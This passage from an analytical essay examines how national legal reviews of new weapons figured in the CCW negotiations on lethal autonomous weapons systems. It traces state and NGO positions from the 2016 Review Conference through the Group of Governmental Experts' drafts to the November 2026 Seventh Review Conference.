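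States apply most of IHL to themselves, however, and the Protocol's drafters had already considered and dropped an international body for new weapons. Some reviewers are also partly independent. The Swedish government appoints the members of its review delegation, but the delegation is not part of the government. An agency that dislikes the delegation's decision can still appeal to ministers.

The CCW's consensus rule poses a more awkward problem for the critics, because a state that wants LAWS can block a rule against them in Geneva almost as easily as it can approve them at home. Supporters of a ban could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as states did over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the states most interested in the weapons could stay away.

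### What the critics wanted instead

The critics shared many of these objections but wanted different things. Human Rights Watch wanted a pre-emptive ban. When the United States proposed best practices in November 2014, Goose replied in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting* that "the best practice is no acquisition and no use". Human Rights Watch was more accommodating in April 2015, when it said that it could support a new international mechanism for transparency and that reviews could be a useful part of a wider mandate. It particularly wanted states to explain how people keep control of existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy. By November 2015, Goose was telling the CCW's parties that reviews alone would have "no real impact".

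PAX also wanted a ban. Struyk welcomed the proposals to publish procedures and collect best practices but wanted the CCW to pursue them separately or in parallel. Struyk worried that if work on reviews came first, LAWS might exist before states turned to a ban, and thought their development would be irreversible.

The ICRC valued legal reviews, which its own guide had done much to promote, and was not asking for a ban at these meetings. But it said in November 2015 that states could not leave the fundamental questions about human control "solely" to reviews. *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to the third informal meeting, calls stronger national reviews and international talks "complementary and mutually reinforcing". The ICRC asked the Review Conference to focus future work on where to set limits on autonomy. The ICRC's position was probably the easiest of the critical ones to reconcile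 with the American proposal, provided that work on reviews did not displace work on limits.

China and India had strategic reasons to doubt legal reviews. Boulanin places them with Russia among the military powers that valued autonomy but feared that an arms race would widen the American lead. American reviews of American weapons could hardly relieve that fear. India also warned in 2016 that LAWS could make a conflict between evenly matched opponents more likely to escalate. In 2015 China and India both complained that reviews had little transparency, yet they called it premature to discuss transparency.

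Zambia also thought reviews insufficient and wanted a ban kept "on the table". This was more cautious than the campaigners' position, and Wareham did not count Zambia among the states calling for a ban.

The NGO Article 36 wanted a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks. It also wanted to take reviews out of the LAWS debate and improve them for all weapons. Calls to do more about reviews predated that debate. An international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference had called for rigorous, multidisciplinary reviews in 2003, and the CCW's Fourth Review Conference had urged states to conduct them.

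With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, the NGO was studying how regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom deal with medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and the less-lethal weapons that police use. In these fields too, officials have to judge risks to human health that they do not fully understand. The early findings suggested that states should:

- review weapons in several phases, with experts from different disciplines;
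- assess effects on health carefully and consider publishing some results;
- repeat reviews automatically, and whenever new evidence of harm appears;
- have independent bodies enforce compliance;
- make it clear which politicians answer for the outcome.

Belgium's commission already has a military doctor among its six permanent members, and a Dutch approval can require another review after a set period. Independent enforcement would be a much larger change, because a defence ministry reviews weapons that it wants, whereas a medicines regulator does not usually want to buy the drugs it reviews. Minor accepted that not every part of these systems would transfer to weapons.

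Separating the two subjects would deprive the LAWS talks of the one text that seemed achievable soon. Minor thought work on that text, supposedly a quick step, would take time and resources that states should spend on the main question.

### The missing rule on human control

The central argument in Minor's paper is that legal reviews cannot set a rule on how much human control a weapon needs. Reviewers apply the rules that bind their state, and states have not agreed on such a rule. The argument would hold even if every reviewer were open and diligent, because better reviews would only apply the existing rules more carefully.

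Supporters could reply that no rule is missing. France said in 2016 that IHL already provides a relevant standard and that it could not consider developing or using LAWS unless these weapons could respect IHL in a complex environment. The existing rules give clear answers in many cases. A reviewer has to reject a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, whoever supervises it. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles far from civilian traffic raises few legal doubts. Boulanin noted that the most automated weapons then in service mostly worked in predictable surroundings, for defence and against objects, and the supporters' reply is convincing for weapons of that kind.

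It is less convincing for the weapons that caused the dispute. Even if the munition that searches for armoured vehicles almost never mistakes anything else for one, its owner might want it to search a whole province for three days without supervision. A reviewer who starts from the American view that no specific provision of IHL restricts autonomy could approve it, perhaps with conditions. The NGO Article 36 had argued in April 2015 that IHL requires people to judge each attack in its circumstances, so an attack must be limited enough in time and area for the commander to know those circumstances. A reviewer who accepted that reading would find three days over a province too much. Both reviewers would be applying existing law, and exchanging procedures would not settle which reading was right.

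No treaty says exactly how much suffering is unnecessary, but states agree that unnecessary suffering is unlawful, and lawyers apply the prohibition. States did not agree that IHL requires any particular degree of human control, so reviewers could not work out an answer in the same way. Minor's inference is therefore sound if it is narrowed slightly to say that better reviews cannot settle a disagreement between governments about what the law requires.

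A treaty might not settle it completely either. The briefing paper lists four proposed elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment with the possibility of intervening; and accountability. These would give reviewers more to check than they have now. But unless the treaty specified it, reviewers would still have to decide how predictable the technology must be and how quickly a person must be able to intervene.

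Reviews could help states write such a rule. If governments disclosed the limits they had placed on existing autonomous weapons, and why, negotiators could see where national practices already matched. The results would be evidence of what armed forces consider workable, though they would not bind other states. States would have to share the outcomes of their reviews for this to work, as well as their procedures.

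Finding a weapon lawful in a review does not answer the ethical objection to it. The ICRC told the 2016 meeting that people might insist on keeping decisions to kill in human hands whether or not autonomous weapons were lawful.

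## What states agreed in 2016, and what followed

The 2016 talks produced three documents that deal with weapons reviews. The experts who met in April adopted recommendations to the Review Conference by consensus. Their chair, Michael Biontino, wrote a separate report in a personal capacity, which did not bind any government. In December the parties adopted a Final Declaration. None of the three documents contains an agreement to write the best-practices document that the United States had asked for.

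### The April recommendations and the chair's report

The experts recommended that the Review Conference consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, a formal body open to all parties. Their text also referred to weapons reviews, which India accepted once the others added the words "in the context of LAWS". With that wording, India could acknowledge that reviews were relevant to autonomous weapons without accepting that the CCW should deal with reviews in general, but it took a harder line five months later.

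Biontino presented the chair's report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee on 1 September 2016. According to *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016), written for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, he reported that some states thought existing weapons reviews inadequate for assessing LAWS. He also stressed information sharing and transparency as confidence-building measures, which are steps that make governments less suspicious of one another.

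This was close to what Germany, Biontino's own country, had been proposing since 2015, but the emphasis was the chair's, and states had not agreed to it. The report also called handing decisions of life and death to a machine "unacceptable", a judgment the parties did not repeat in December. In the Final Declaration, they welcomed the three informal meetings but only took note of the chairs' reports, "submitted under their own responsibility".

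### The September dispute

The preparatory committee also discussed a draft of the Final Declaration, and Pakistan asked why it mentioned weapons reviews at all. Pakistan said that the CCW does not require reviews and that Article 36 already covers them. It also argued that the CCW is about collective responsibility, whereas reviews are commitments that each state carries out alone. Russia agreed. China thought the draft need not give reviews so much prominence.

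India said that reviews were not a legal obligation and that the CCW could not rely on them, because practice was not uniform and states could keep part of it confidential. India and Pakistan are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so it was at least arguable that they had no obligation to conduct reviews. Russia and China are parties, so they are plainly obliged to conduct them, whatever the wording of the CCW's declaration.

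Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States defended the passages as a way to promote the Convention's aims. The ICRC called reviews a "logical and necessary element of CCW implementation", because a state needs a way to ensure that its armed forces do not acquire weapons that break the rules. It also recommended that states share their experience of conducting reviews.

The ICRC's answer deals well with Pakistan's first objection. A government that has promised not to use blinding lasers has to check whether a new laser is one, even if the treaty never mentions checking. The answer deals less well with the objection about collective responsibility, which resembles the campaigners' complaint in April that each government would be judging its own weapons. The four objecting states and the campaigners drew very different conclusions from this objection, since Pakistan and the campaigners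 wanted new international rules and Russia did not.

The proposed GGE was less controversial. Roele lists 27 states that explicitly endorsed it, including China and Pakistan. The United States thought a formal group premature and preferred more informal discussion. That preference was in some tension with its request for a document, which someone would have had to draft. Russia was also cautious.

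### What the parties adopted in December

The Fifth Review Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. Its declaration, printed in the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), deals with weapons reviews in two places.

In paragraph 12, the parties commit to urging states that do not yet review new weapons to start doing so, and to supporting them. The paragraph covers all weapons and omits the limit to LAWS that India had obtained in April.

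In paragraph 31, the states recall "the obligation to determine" whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The wording follows Article 36 almost phrase by phrase but does not name it, and leaves open who has the obligation. A party to the Protocol could read it as a reminder of its treaty duty, while a state outside the Protocol could join the consensus and still maintain that it had no such duty.

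Neither paragraph mentions sharing or transparency. Supporters of reviews had kept the subject in the declaration against the wishes of four military powers, which was a modest success. But the Fourth Review Conference had already urged states to conduct reviews in 2011, before the CCW had held any meetings on LAWS, so the parties had ended up roughly where they started after three years of discussion.

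The objectors may also have gained something in the drafting. One of the passages that Pakistan questioned in September was in the draft's second section. In the adopted declaration, the second section lists actions for the next five years, on which the chair of the parties' annual meeting has to report. It covers new members, compliance reports, sponsorship and finance, but not weapons reviews. The parties had promised to "support" states that did not yet review weapons, but they assigned nobody to do this and required nobody to report on whether it happened. None of the conference's nine decisions concerns reviews either.

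Paragraph 12 is addressed to states that do not conduct reviews. The best-practices document the United States requested would also have been for states that do, and would have given more detail, describing how to test a weapon, examine its controls and judge its reliability.

CCW states had produced such material on improvised bombs. According to the same declaration, experts working under the convention's protocol on mines and booby-traps maintained a compilation of guidelines and best practices on these bombs and had agreed on a voluntary questionnaire about national capacities. But armed groups make most improvised bombs, so a government that shares advice about them reveals little about its own arsenal. Legal reviews concern the weapons that governments want for themselves, which probably explains much of the difference.

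The conference followed the April meeting's recommendation on LAWS. Its first decision created the GGE, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair and ten days of meetings planned for 2017. Five of those days were cancelled because of unpaid contributions to the CCW, and the group first met in November.

### Reviews in the GGE, 2017 to 2023

States continued to discuss exchanging review practices in the GGE, but as a minor topic. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had both called for best practices at the informal meetings, submitted a joint working paper on weapons review mechanisms. Argentina proposed strengthening these mechanisms in 2018, and in 2019 it circulated a questionnaire on how states conduct their reviews.

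In November 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS. One of them, on reviews, requires states to apply the test in Article 36 "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". This is firmer than urging states to do so, but a state that denies having such an obligation can still accept it. Like the 2016 declaration, the principle does not mention the exchange of information.

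In the GGE's report that year, the experts agreed that states were free to decide how to conduct reviews, although a voluntary exchange of best practices "could be beneficial", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Governments usually cite these two reasons for withholding their reviews, so even states reluctant to share them could accept this wording.

In March 2022 the United States revived its idea of a document and, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed a non-binding text of principles and good practices on LAWS. The United Kingdom had doubted the value of additional guidelines in 2015. The Sixth Review Conference had instructed the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). The group did not adopt the six countries' text.

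### The draft of 2025 and the report of 2026

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on LAWS, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a draft that the group kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the 18 December 2025 version of that draft, and all agreement in it was provisional.

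The draft lists legal reviews first among the steps states should take before deploying LAWS and, where applicable, throughout the weapons' life. It encourages the voluntary exchange of "relevant practices", again subject to security and commercial secrecy. Over six years, the wording on such exchanges had changed from "could be beneficial" to "encouraged".

Under a separate provision, states should review any development or modification that significantly changes how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This is close to Buchan's test of a material change, and just as hard to apply to retrained software. The standard is also narrower than for the first review, because a modified system has to be checked only against IHL rather than international law in general. The draft does reduce the problem in another way, because states should ensure that a system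 cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

The draft includes much of the comprehensive review that the Americans had described in 2016. Under the draft, states should test LAWS using realistic simulations of the places where they would operate, make sure that commanders and operators understand what the systems can and cannot do, and provide training and understandable controls. But the draft covers each of these in only a sentence or two. An official setting up a review procedure would learn that testing is necessary, but not how to do it or how good the results have to be.

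The draft's rules on use matter more to reviewers. One prohibits using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Another calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that accommodates both the American and the campaigners' vocabulary. To achieve it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A reviewer assessing a munition meant to search a whole province for three days would have more guidance than in 2016 and could insist on limits, though the reviewer's own government would still decide how many days were too many.

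The section on reviews sets out what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against the weapons, objected to this wording in *Box IV* (2026), its March 2026 statement to the GGE. It asked the GGE to delete the reference to additional obligations because it wanted the whole text to become legally binding. The complaint was reasonable even under existing law, since parties to Additional Protocol I are already legally obliged to review new weapons.

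States still disagreed about the provisions in the last week of the GGE's mandate. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Peru attached particular importance, on the day before the group was due to finish, to keeping the legal reviews, including those of modified systems, and to the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability. India wanted more discussion of paragraph 37, which now contained the reviews, and said that the group had given some other parts of the text more attention. It also wanted the verbs chosen carefully so that the wording would not suggest a binding instrument.

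Türkiye stated its interpretation of the report on 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted it. A United Nations transcript shows that its delegation counted paragraph 37 among the passages worded with "must", a stronger verb than the December draft had used for reviews. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the paragraph on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and denied that accepting it meant recognising a rule of customary law. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The disagreement that the drafters had avoided in paragraph 31 of the 2016 declaration therefore remained ten years later.

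The group also lost a provision in the December draft under which states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that they could not use in compliance with IHL, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. This would have given a failed review a clear consequence, since the state could not have the weapon. The chair removed the provision in the final week, to the regret of Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines. Chile also regretted that the text did not give explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability, although a good test record is least informative to a reviewer when nobody can explain the system.

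In August the ICRC praised an earlier draft of the report in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for reflecting areas where governments were converging. The United Kingdom called the adopted report "a significant milestone" when the chair presented it to the next preparatory committee, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted a treaty to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which legal reviews produce when governments disagree about the law. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

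### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, after overnight talks. It endorsed the GGE's elements, including the provisions on legal reviews. The fullest account of its final document, the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), mentions no separate decision on weapons reviews. According to the report, the parties could not adopt an agenda or formally review how the Convention was working. In 2016, they had recalled the obligation to review new weapons in the part of their declaration that reviewed the Convention's operation.

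The parties instructed the Group of Governmental Experts to draw up, by consensus, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems and to report in 2028. The group is to specify how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, consider measures that would help states implement that law, and examine whether it needs further development. The group will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

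A majority of states had wanted more. Seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol within a year, and a proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence fits the outcome that other reports describe. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

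The American position had changed little since 2014, when the United States had hoped to have its best practices ready within two years. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it again asked for a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031.

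Before the decision, the ICRC had pointed out that the GGE agreed mainly on general principles of IHL. The ICRC said that a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects had broad support but was left out of the final text. This was probably the most useful of the proposed rules for reviewers, because it would have required them to reject a weapon whose behaviour nobody could establish.

The choice between a protocol and a non-binding text will affect the duty to review new weapons. A protocol that required reviews would bind every state that joined it, including any that had not joined Additional Protocol I, and would make Türkiye's reservation about customary law largely irrelevant for those states. A non-binding text would leave that duty unchanged. The GGE is due to resume work on 1 March 2027.
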